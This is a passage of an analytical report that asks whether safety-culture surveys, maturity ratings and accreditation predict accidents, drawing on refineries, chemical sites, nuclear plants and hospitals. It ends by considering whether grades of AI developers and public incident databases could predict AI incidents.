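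The link is weak partly because a survey is several steps away from an accident. In the usual theory, a good climate makes people work more safely, and safer work leads to fewer accidents. Among individual workers, Christian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between climate and safe behaviour, and one of −0.31 between safe behaviour and accidents. If climate affects accidents only through behaviour, its correlation with accidents should be about 0.49 × −0.31, or −0.15, and they found −0.14. The close match may be partly luck. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) had found the path from climate through behaviour to accidents less clear-cut than researchers commonly assume.

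Under-reporting may also make safety climate look less predictive than it is. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus.

Survey questions can exaggerate the link between safety-culture scores and accidents. Some surveys ask how dangerous the job is, which has more to do with the work than with the company's attitude to safety. Firefighting, for example, is dangerous even under good management. Beus and colleagues found that questionnaires with more of these off-topic questions had stronger correlations with past injuries, but not with future ones. Someone who has just been hurt will naturally call the job dangerous. Of the topics surveyed, employees' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

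### A test that allowed for earlier accidents

Surveying workers before counting accidents does not completely rule out reverse causation. If a workplace has had accidents for years, they could lower this year's score, and more could follow next year for reasons unrelated to safety climate. Researchers therefore have to adjust for earlier accidents.

*Is perception of safety climate a relevant predictor for occupational accidents?* (2018) followed 3,864 Danish blue-collar workers from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 they answered five questions about safety climate, and the researchers counted the problems each worker reported. In 2014 the same workers said whether a work accident in the past 12 months had kept them off work for more than a day. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, occupation, lifestyle and accidents reported in 2012.

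Workers who had reported two problems had 1.84 times the odds of an accident compared with workers who had reported none. For those who had reported three or more, about one worker in six, the odds ratio was 2.22 (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 3.09). If 5% of the workers with no problems had an accident, that ratio would mean about 10% of those with three or more did.

This study is better evidence of prediction than most of those in the meta-analyses, because the workers' climate answers improved the prediction of accidents even after accounting for their accident histories. But the workers reported both the climate and the accidents. Someone who readily notices problems at work may also be more likely to remember an accident two years later, and adjusting for earlier accidents probably removes only part of the resulting bias. The study also compared individual workers, while a regulator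 would have to compare employers.

### Texas City

Most of these accidents are falls, cuts and strained backs. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and releases of dangerous chemicals, which are much rarer and can kill many people at once. A company can be good at preventing injuries and bad at process safety, as BP learned at its refinery in Texas City, Texas.

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at a BP refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, blamed organisational and safety failings at all levels of BP. At the board's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel of 11 members under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent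 Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries.

BP had become better at preventing ordinary injuries. The panel concluded that the company "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable too (quoted by the trade journalist Uchenna Izundu). The U.S. Department of Energy (2007) said in an advisory that the injury figures gave BP false confidence and that the company did not hold managers accountable for process safety.

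A refinery can reduce injuries with handrails, gloves and reminders to lift with a straight back, but these won't stop a pipe corroding or repair a faulty gauge. A pipe can corrode for years without hurting anyone. Similarly, an AI developer could halve the number of wrong answers its chatbot gives without making its most dangerous model any harder to steal.

The Texas City explosion is strong evidence against using everyday injuries to predict disasters, but weaker evidence that culture scores predict them. The panel surveyed refinery workers about process safety in 2006, after the explosion, so its survey could not have predicted the accident. The panel found "material deficiencies" at all five refineries, but only one had the disaster. An assessor who rated all five as dangerous in 2004 would have been right about the deficiencies but unable to tell which refinery would have the explosion.

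### Fires and leaks at a chemical company

Payne and colleagues tested whether a survey could predict process incidents. For 62 sites with usable data, they compared answers to 12 statements about process safety with each site's releases, fires and property damage in the year before the survey and the year after. They evidently used the same 2007 survey as Bergman and colleagues, since both papers report 8,198 responses from a multinational chemical company. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence.

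Agreement with the statement "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site" was the best predictor. Sites where more people agreed tended to have fewer small fires in the following year (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer of the more serious releases (−0.42). Prompt correction of safety problems also predicted both, at −0.34 and −0.29. Payne and colleagues suggest that ordinary workers may not know whether the equipment is in good repair, but anyone can see whether the site is tidy.

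Some statements that seem more important had almost no correlation with the same two outcomes (between −0.05 and 0.06). These included the statements that operators have the power to shut equipment down when a safety device fails and that managers look at process safety in their audits. Payne and colleagues suggest that the sites hardly differed because so many workers felt able to take corrective action. But in their own figures, site averages varied more on the shutdown statement than on housekeeping, which counts against this explanation.

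Some of the successes may also be due to chance. With 12 statements, three kinds of incident, four levels of severity and two years, the researchers calculated 288 correlations. About 14 should pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck alone, and 15 did. All 15 were in the expected direction, which luck would not normally produce, and 14 of them involved housekeeping or prompt correction. However, a site with many small fires is likely to have other incidents too, so those 14 correlations are not separate confirmations. The researchers also counted incidents per site, not per employee, so some of the pattern may come from large sites being untidier and having more incidents.

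Housekeeping correlated with small fires about as strongly before the survey (−0.40) as after it (−0.44). The simplest explanation is that some sites stay untidy and keep having fires. A survey could help identify those sites, as could the previous year's fire records.

### How long a survey stays useful

Beus and colleagues found that climate scores predicted injuries less well when researchers counted the injuries over a longer period. Bergman and colleagues examined this month by month, using over 14,000 incident records from two years before the survey to two years after. They adjusted for several differences between sites, including how hazardous the chemical processes were, and calculated how much of the remaining variation in incident rates the climate score explained.

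In the table, a minor incident is one that needed no more than first aid or did less than $10,000 of damage. A more serious one might be a broken bone or a fire that did between $10,000 and $150,000 of damage. Each row covers the whole period since the survey.

| Months since survey | Variation explained: minor incidents | More serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 4.6% |
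| 3 | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 12 | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 24 | 5.4% | 0.9% |

The survey remained useful for predicting minor incidents for two years, but lost most of its value for predicting more serious ones after three months. Bergman and colleagues therefore recommend surveying at least every quarter and possibly every month. If they are right, a regulator who surveyed developers once a year would be relying on outdated information most of the time, and a culture score should not remain valid for anywhere near the three years that a CMMI rating does.

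The three-month limit is far from certain. It comes from one company with 42 sites, and a single month contains few serious incidents, so the high figure for the first month could be partly due to chance. Because the sample was small, the researchers treated anything above 1% as meaningful instead of relying on tests of statistical significance. Other results on timing are inconsistent. Bergman and colleagues describe a five-year study in which work groups' scores in the second year predicted accidents in the fifth year but not in the third or fourth. The Danish workers' answers still predicted accidents more than a year later, though that study measured individuals.

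The score did not predict near misses at all, perhaps because sites with a better climate report more of them.

Past incidents predicted later ones much better than the climate score did. A site's rate of more serious incidents in the year before the survey had a correlation of 0.71 with its rate in the year after. Before any adjustment, the climate score's correlation with that later rate was only 0.08, and in the wrong direction, with higher scores going with slightly more incidents. For minor incidents, the correlations were 0.90 for the past rate and −0.21 for the climate score. Much of this must be because a site with hazardous processes one year still has them the next. But a regulator deciding where to send inspectors would want to know which sites are dangerous, whatever the reason, and at this company the incident records would have identified them better than the survey.

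Incident records provide no data on accidents that have not happened yet. The company had a further category for incidents that killed or permanently disabled someone, or did more than $150,000 of damage, but in four years there were too few of these for Bergman and colleagues to analyse.

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have the same problem, but more severely. They adopted the idea of safety culture after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, but for years had little data on whether it mattered. An earlier review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that evidence linking culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones.

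Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed staff at 63 nuclear sites, 97% of those operating in the United States, between June and August 2010. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site and got usable answers from 2,876 in total, or about 46 per site. The final safety-culture score used 60 statements, such as whether safety takes priority over production. The researchers compared each site's average score with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

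| Measure | Correlation with score, 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

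With 63 sites, a correlation weaker than about 0.25 could easily be chance. By that standard, the overall score was related to six of the 11 measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. The 2011 result is encouraging, and it is the better test of prediction because the 2010 figures include events from the months before the survey. Almost every American plant took part, so the researchers could not have picked plants that suited their conclusion.

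But the 2011 correlations do not adjust for the plants' performance in 2010. A plant with old equipment might have had shutdowns in both years and unhappy staff in between. Several of the 11 measures also depend on the judgement of NRC inspectors, who may be quicker to attribute a finding to wider weaknesses if the plant has a poor reputation. The researchers took some survey statements from the NRC's inspection programme, so the survey and the inspections may partly have measured the same thing. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the nuclear industry's safety organisation. This gave them unusually good data, but both bodies had an interest in the result.

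Some questions were also too easy to agree with. Answers to the questions on personal responsibility for safety, including whether it is the respondent's job to raise concerns, averaged 6.54 out of 7 and were unrelated to most of the performance measures. If a regulator used the survey to decide how closely to supervise a plant, staff would have a reason to answer the other questions just as favourably.

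None of the 11 measures is a nuclear accident, because these are so rare that Morrow and colleagues had to use smaller events. Waiting for more data would not solve the problem. If each of the 63 sites had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there would be one about every 16 years across all the sites, and researchers would need roughly 160 years to collect ten. They therefore have to assume that the smaller events share some of their causes with the large ones, which is more plausible for an emergency shutdown of a reactor than for a sprained ankle in the car park.

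## Do culture scores and accreditation predict harm in hospitals?

Hospitals whose staff rate their hospital's safety highly tend to have fewer complications, but most large studies have found no reliable link between these ratings and deaths. Accreditation, which most American hospitals pay for, is associated with slightly fewer readmissions and perhaps slightly fewer deaths. Hospitals with advanced computer systems get better safety grades, though their patients don't clearly do better.

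Researchers can test whether scores predict harm more easily in hospitals than in refineries or nuclear plants, because there are thousands of hospitals and harm is common in them. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reports that one in ten or more hospital patients suffer an adverse event, defined as an unintended act or omission in care that harms a patient or could do so. Outside bodies also keep records. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, tracks its patients' deaths and readmissions, whatever the hospital chooses to report.

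Researchers can also adjust for how ill the patients were, so that a hospital doesn't look dangerous because it takes the sickest patients. For this risk adjustment, a statistical model uses each patient's age, illnesses and other details to estimate how many deaths a typical hospital would have had with the same patients. Researchers then divide the hospital's actual deaths by that estimate. A hospital with 90 deaths and an estimate of 100 has a ratio of 0.9. A small hospital with 10 deaths and an estimate of 8 has a ratio of 1.25, which is worse even though fewer patients died.

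### The hospital survey

The usual measure of culture is the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The original version has 44 questions, according to *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?* The questions cover seven aspects of culture in the respondent's own unit and three in the whole hospital, plus four outcomes as staff see them.

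A hospital's score is the percentage of favourable answers. The favourable answer is to agree with a statement such as "we work together as an effective team" and to disagree that the pace of work is so rushed that it harms patient safety. *Patient safety culture in resource-limited healthcare settings* used a version of the survey with ten dimensions and found that 85% of staff gave the favourable answer to the first statement and 45% to the second. The average was 74% for teamwork and 35.5% for reporting incidents, and the overall score was 47%.

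Averaging the same survey's four staffing questions into a single score tells us very little about staffing. The share of favourable answers ranged from 17% to 79% across the four questions, and people who answered one favourably were hardly more likely to answer the others favourably (Cronbach's alpha was 0.19, and the survey's developers want at least 0.6).

### Complications and deaths

In one of the larger tests, published in 2010, Mardon and colleagues compared survey answers from 56,480 staff at 179 American hospitals with a combined rate of eight kinds of harm, such as an object left inside a patient after surgery. The harm rates came from discharge records and allowed for patients' risk, and the comparison also adjusted for the number of beds and the type of owner. Better scores on nearly all of the 15 culture measures went with lower harm rates, and the link was statistically significant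 for seven. For those seven, a hospital scoring one standard deviation higher had a harm rate between 0.15 and 0.41 standard deviations lower.

This is a moderate effect, but it is doubtful evidence that culture scores predict harm. The harm happened in 2005, and nearly all the surveys took place in 2005 and 2006, so many staff may have answered after the harm had occurred. The harm could then have influenced their answers, a problem that also affected research on industrial safety climate.

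Vikan and colleagues found 34 studies of the question, and 76% of them reported that better culture went with less harm. That percentage makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It apparently counts a study of 44 neonatal intensive care units in which culture was related to only one of nine measures, the rate of infections. In seven of the 34 studies, the nurses who rated the culture also estimated from memory how often patients came to harm, and six of those seven found a link. Nurses who are unhappy with their hospital may well rate it badly on both.

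Research on burnout among health workers has the same weakness. *Burnout and patient safety*, a critique of earlier reviews, describes a meta-analysis that concluded from 19 studies that burnout makes care less safe. Only two of the 19 had objective data on patients, and neither found a link.

Six of the studies in Vikan and colleagues' review compared about 50 hospitals or more and took their outcomes from patient records:

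| Year | Hospitals | Outcome | Result for hospitals with better culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 52 | Surgical complications and deaths | No link with either |
| 2009 | 91 | 12 kinds of complication | Fewer complications |
| 2010 (Mardon) | 179 | Eight kinds of harm | Less harm on 7 of 15 culture measures |
| 2017 (Olds) | 600 | Deaths in hospital | Fewer deaths, until adjusted for nurses' working environment |
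| 2018 | 171 | Deaths within 30 days | No link |
| 2019 | 49 | Surgical complications, deaths, readmissions | Fewer complications, no link with the others |

Three of the four studies that measured complications found fewer in hospitals with better culture. None of the four that measured deaths found a link to culture that remained after adjustment. A smaller Norwegian study, of 20 hospitals, did find more deaths within seven days where staff gave the safety climate low scores.

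The largest of the six, by Olds, used answers from 27,009 nurses and the records of 852,974 patients. The review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* reports that better culture scores went with 8% lower odds of death. The link disappeared when the researchers took account of the nurses' working environment. This doesn't prove that culture is unimportant, since a good working environment may be how a hospital gets a good safety culture. But an inspector who already knew about the nurses' working conditions would have learned nothing more about deaths from the culture survey.

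Reviews of multiple studies disagree too. Vikan and colleagues describe a 2013 meta-analysis of ten studies that found no significant link, and a 2017 review that included many kinds of workplace culture and found a favourable one. *Nurses' perception of patient safety culture* (2025) covers 12 studies of 6,001 nurses in Iranian hospitals. Five linked better culture with preventing adverse events, but their odds ratios ran from 0.61 to 2.28, on both sides of 1, which means no effect. Some of the studies may have measured the odds of harm and others the odds of avoiding it. *Safety climate and safety behavior and outcomes* (2026) reviews 43 studies and draws conclusions about how staff and patients behave, but it doesn't estimate how much harm a better climate prevents.

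Gama, Saraiva and colleagues (2026), in *Association between patient safety culture, adverse events, and essential practices during childbirth*, compared six public maternity hospitals in Brazil. They read the charts of 2,183 births and counted ten types of bad outcome, including deaths, blood transfusions and injuries to the baby. Hospitals with higher culture scores had fewer bad outcomes, and the rank correlation of −0.94 is almost too strong to believe. Ranking the hospitals by culture score gave the same order as ranking them from fewest to most bad outcomes, except that the top two were swapped.

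However, Gama and colleagues did not adjust for patients' risk, and the three of the six hospitals that took referrals of high-risk pregnancies had the lowest culture scores. Difficult pregnancies could explain the bad outcomes, and the strain of handling those pregnancies might explain some of the negative survey answers. One hospital's score is also based on only 15 respondents.

### Paying for accreditation

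American hospitals must pass an inspection to receive Medicare payments. They can have a state agency inspect them or pay a private accrediting organisation approved by the government. About three-quarters choose private accreditation, and the Joint Commission has more than 80% of that market.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspection. The study used about 4.2 million Medicare admissions from 2014, for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery. It adjusted for patients' age, sex, illnesses and eligibility for a programme for the poor, and for hospital characteristics such as size, ownership and teaching status. It also compared hospitals within the same region.

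| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 points (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Deaths, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmissions, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.6) |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation had no meaningful association with mortality. The difference among medical patients had a p-value of 0.03, which missed the threshold of 0.0125 they had set because they were making four comparisons. That caution was proper, but the estimate is about four fewer deaths per 1,000 medical patients, and the data are compatible with anything from one to eight. A difference of that size is large enough that a hospital manager could reasonably want to know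 whether it is real.

There is also good reason to doubt that accreditation caused the better results, because hospitals with more money are probably more likely to pay for accreditation and might have done better anyway. Patients gave accredited hospitals an average of 3.2 stars out of five, against 3.4 for the others. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better overall than those accredited by a rival.

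Every hospital in the study was inspected in some way, so we cannot tell from the results whether inspection itself works. The results suggest that a private certificate adds little to a government inspection. They also mostly apply to small hospitals, since only 76 of the 1,063 state-inspected hospitals had 100 beds or more.

Lam and colleagues argue that accreditation this expensive should at least lead to better care, and that the United States should consider substantially rethinking it. They suggest that it may disappoint because inspectors focus more on staffing, facilities and procedures than on what happens to patients. Maturity appraisals have a similar emphasis. Before accepting a paid certificate in place of its own inspection, an AI regulator would want evidence that certified developers cause less harm, and the evidence from American hospitals provides little support for assuming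 that they do.

Defenders of accreditation thought the study had used the wrong measures. Pellegrini (2019) replied that research should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. He cited 170 articles that included a statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification, 22 were neutral, nine were mixed and four were negative. But counting articles gives a small improvement in one procedure the same weight as a large drop in deaths.

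A more useful systematic review, restricted to patients' outcomes, is still fairly favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* found 24 such studies, of which 15 reported benefits, five reported no benefit and none reported overall harm. The comparisons of death rates that favoured accreditation came only from the American and Danish programmes. In some of these studies, patients did better at hospitals that met most of the accreditor's standards than at hospitals that met few, so the detailed inspection results may be more useful than the certificate. The Defense Department's officials similarly advised buyers to look past a supplier's overall maturity level.

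South Korean evidence is mixed in the same way. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* found that heart-attack patients at accredited hospitals were somewhat less likely to die within 30 days, but their readmission rates and length of stay were no better. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after hospitals gained accreditation, though treatment may have been improving over those years anyway.

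The visits themselves may do some good. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) looked at patients who happened to be admitted while Joint Commission inspectors were on site. According to Lam and colleagues, mortality fell during the week of the visit and then returned to its usual level. Inspectors therefore apparently see a hospital when it is safer than usual, even when the visit is unannounced.

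### Digital maturity

Hospitals also have a maturity model in the style of the CMM. The Electronic Medical Record Adoption Model (EMRAM), from the non-profit Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS), rates a hospital's computer systems from 0 to 7. At level 0, the laboratory, pharmacy and scanning departments have not all connected their systems to the patient's electronic record. At level 4, doctors order drugs and tests by computer. At level 7, the hospital combines data from many outside sources and tracks patients' outcomes automatically.

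*Digital Maturity as a Predictor of Quality and Safety Outcomes* (Snowdon, Hussein and colleagues, 2024) compared 162 American hospitals at levels 6 and 7 of digital maturity with 864 at level 0. The more mature hospitals had 3.25 times the odds of a higher safety grade from the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that grades hospitals from A to F.

Much of that could be circular, because Leapfrog's grade gives credit for ordering medication by computer and scanning bar codes before giving it, and a hospital needs both to reach the top EMRAM levels. Employees of Leapfrog and HIMSS, which both had an interest in the result, also helped write the study.

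The differences in separate outcomes are less impressive than the difference in grade. Of five kinds of infection, only bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into large veins) differed significantly. Snowdon and colleagues call the rate 21% lower at advanced hospitals, but their model's figure means it was 21% higher at level 0 hospitals, or about 17% lower at advanced ones. Three of seven other complications were significantly rarer at advanced hospitals, but the differences were tiny, such as 0.07 per 1,000 patients for accidental cuts and punctures. Deaths among surgical patients with treatable complications did not differ significantly.

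The study also cannot show whether each step up the scale helps, because it left out levels 1 to 5, where there were very few hospitals. Snowdon and colleagues suggest that some hospitals put off an assessment until they expect a score they can show to patients and funders. A voluntary AI maturity scheme could easily end up with very few developers at its middle levels too.

Martin, Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the impact of organisational digital maturity on clinical outcomes*, studied 13.1 million admissions to all 136 non-specialist hospital trusts in England. They took each trust's digital maturity from a compulsory national self-assessment of 133 questions, which covered leadership and planning as well as technology. After adjusting for staffing, workload and other features of the trusts, they found no significant link between maturity and deaths, readmissions or complications.

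More mature trusts did provide slightly more "harm-free care", meaning care without problems such as falls and pressure ulcers. The average rate was 93.8%, and it was about 0.4 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of maturity. Even this small difference is hard to interpret because, as Martin and colleagues note, better computer systems may change how completely a hospital records harm. More mature trusts also had more patients with unusually long stays, perhaps because large teaching hospitals have better computers and more complicated cases.

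### Why a safer hospital can report more harm

Many hospitals count harm through reports from their own staff, so their counts have the same weakness as those of the imaginary AI developers compared earlier. A better culture should reduce harm but also increase the share of it that staff report. A wrong dose enters the hospital's records only if somebody notices it, thinks it worth reporting, and feels safe enough to report it.

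Suppose a hospital has 200 harmful events a year and staff report 20% of them. New managers then cut the number of events to 100 a year and persuade staff to report 60% of them. To compare other measures, suppose also that outside reviewers who read every patient's chart would find 80% of the events both before and after the change, that one event in 20 is fatal, and that another 190 patients a year die of their illnesses however good the care is.

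| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harmful events | 200 | 100 | −50% |
| Share that staff report | 20% | 60% | three times as large |
| Incidents in the hospital's records | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| Events that outside reviewers find | 160 | 80 | −50% |
| All deaths | 200 | 195 | −2.5% |

The hospital is twice as safe, but its recorded incidents have risen by 50%. If the share of incidents reported had only doubled, the recorded number would have stayed the same.

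Surveys support the idea that culture affects reporting. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* surveyed staff at Lebanese hospitals, with about 6,000 respondents on most questions. Staff who said they heard back about errors also tended to say that errors were reported more often (a correlation of 0.38). Freedom from punishment was much more weakly correlated with reporting (0.12), which suggests that people stop reporting mainly when nothing seems to come of it. Feedback about errors was also associated with a higher number of reports and a better overall safety grade. The survey recorded staff opinions, so it cannot establish how much harm patients suffered.

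A high number of reports can therefore be a sign of either a good team or a bad one. Partly for this reason, *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a review of nine papers, reached no clear conclusion on whether patients are safer where staff feel able to speak up. Mardon and colleagues studied 179 American hospitals and found no significant correlation between the number of events staff said they had reported and the complication rate in discharge records.

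The reporting problem hardly affects death counts, because a death leaves an official record even if it happens at home weeks later. It also has little effect on readmission counts, since a second hospital stay produces another bill. But illness causes most deaths, so a large improvement in safety can barely change the number of deaths. In the example, halving the harm reduced deaths by only 2.5%, which a study could easily miss. This may be one reason why culture scores have predicted deaths so poorly.

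Chart review by outsiders is more sensitive, because reviewers look through a sample of patients' records for signs that something went wrong, whether or not anyone filed a report. Vikan and colleagues describe a chart review of 640 records from eight units in two Palestinian hospitals, which found fewer adverse events in units with better culture. A much larger review of 9,821 charts from 62 American emergency departments found no fewer preventable adverse events in departments with better culture, but 1.79 times as many near misses that staff had caught. Staff in those departments may have been better at catching mistakes, or only better at recording them.

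The results of chart review depend somewhat on what staff record, and also on the method used. Studies have found adverse events in anywhere from 2.9% to 21.9% of hospital patients. An inspector would need to use the same method at every hospital.

The number of reports becomes useful when it can be compared with what outside reviewers find. In the example, the hospital recorded a quarter as many events as the reviewers found in the first year, and three-quarters as many in the second. An inspector who saw only the hospital's records would have put it on a watch list just as it became safer. AI companies also control most of the records of their own incidents, so a regulator would need independent access to a sample of how people use their models to make a similar check.

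## Do assessments of AI developers predict AI incidents?

No one yet knows whether AI developers with better safety assessments have fewer incidents. Researchers have graded the leading developers in detail, but the two main sets of grades do not include a comparison with later incidents. Such a comparison would be difficult because there are only about a dozen developers and the public record of incidents depends heavily on what journalists notice. In 2026 several organisations with fairly good reputations for safety had alarming incidents. These show that a good grade does not rule out an incident, but they are weak evidence on whether grades are useful.

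### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then gave each company one letter grade in each of the domains closest to their own field, and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domains to get each company's overall score.

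| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | D− | No |
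| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | No |

These scores would be a poor choice for testing prediction, mainly because they already take incidents into account. The Current Harms domain includes the company's record of major safety incidents and its response to them, along with safety benchmarks, user privacy and several other matters. xAI's F in that domain means it scored below 0.7 there. Without that domain, xAI's average over the other five is between 0.64 and 0.78, about level with Z.ai (0.66 to 0.72) and Alibaba Cloud (0.64 to 0.70). If a study found that low-scoring companies had more incidents, this might be partly because the reviewers already knew about those incidents when they scored the companies.

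Most of the evidence is also public, so companies control much of what the reviewers see. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It also admits that it is hard to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Well-run companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may earn a better grade, since taking part in the survey is one of the indicators.

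The reviewers could not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. The institute also concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. It does look at whether employees feel able to report concerns, which a written policy may not reveal. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, for example, but the company was also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise it.

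Other indicators have little to do with next year's incidents. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could sign that statement and still release a badly tested chatbot.

### Scoring what companies promise

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying severe risks from its models and acting on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so anyone can check them. The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers agreed.

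The median score was only 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. A company that matched the industry's best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Three of the criteria concern culture. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on the criterion for building awareness of risk into daily work. The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for commitments such as regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. xAI scored 50%, partly for saying that it might survey its employees about future developments in AI. On "speak-up culture", xAI scored 75% because it promised to protect whistleblowers, while OpenAI scored 25%.

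Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that xAI has a better safety culture than most of its rivals, but the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for governance and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. The two results are compatible, because Stelling and colleagues scored what xAI had written and the institute looked for what xAI had done. But a regulator would treat xAI quite differently depending on which assessment it relied on.

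Five companies appear in both assessments. Both rank Anthropic first for governance and OpenAI second. Stelling and colleagues rank xAI third (16%), Meta fourth (15%) and Google DeepMind last (12%), whereas the institute ranks Google DeepMind third and xAI last. The rank correlation is 0.6, and random rankings of five companies would agree at least that closely about one time in six.

Stelling and colleagues warn that companies' commitments may not reflect their practice, and leave the link between the two to later research. They found that on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the five with the most capable models. One of their explanations is that such companies face less pressure to keep their commitments, so they can more easily make ambitious ones. There are signs that practice falls short of commitments at the leading companies too. Gioino (2026), in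 *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports the view of AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

Legal requirements could weaken any predictive value that framework scores have. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) describes a similar effect in cybersecurity. Companies that warned investors about cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. The link weakened after the US securities regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include the warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed. Similarly, once the law requires every developer to publish a framework, a good one may mostly reflect good legal advice.

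### What the incident databases count

Testing any of these scores also requires knowing which companies had incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues merged three public databases and counted 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. They define an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and they count a continuing episode and any lawsuits that follow as one incident. About two-thirds of the incidents came from an automated monitor that groups news reports, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

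The companies contributed very little to this record. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 of the incidents with filings that a company involved had made to the US securities regulator. Companies had reported 33 of them (1.7%) there. They may have disclosed others in blog posts or to a different regulator. Still, a database built on press coverage will miss most incidents that neither a journalist nor the company publicised.

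The companies with the best grades are among those with the most recorded incidents. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has the most of any company listed with the US regulator. Among private companies, OpenAI has the most, followed by TikTok, Anthropic and X. Anthropic, which has the best overall grade in the index, has more recorded incidents than X, the social network where xAI's chatbot became notorious. These counts probably depend more on how many people use and write about each company's products than on how carefully each company works. Popular open-source packages had more reported vulnerabilities for similar reasons.

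Allmendinger and colleagues also ran something close to a test of whether companies' own warnings predict incidents. They sorted risks into 24 types and checked whether the company had warned investors about the relevant type before each incident. It had in 45% of cases. When they randomly shuffled the types among each company's incidents in the same year, the warnings still matched 45% of the time, so overall the warnings predicted the kind of harm no better than chance. They did slightly better than chance for system failures (62% against 54%) and far worse for harms to society such as disinformation (1% against 29%).

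That result is only weak evidence of how well safety grades would predict incidents. Companies write these warnings to inform investors about financial risks, and many harms to the public cost the company nothing. The test was also about predicting which kind of incident a company would have, while a regulator mainly wants to know which companies will have more incidents.

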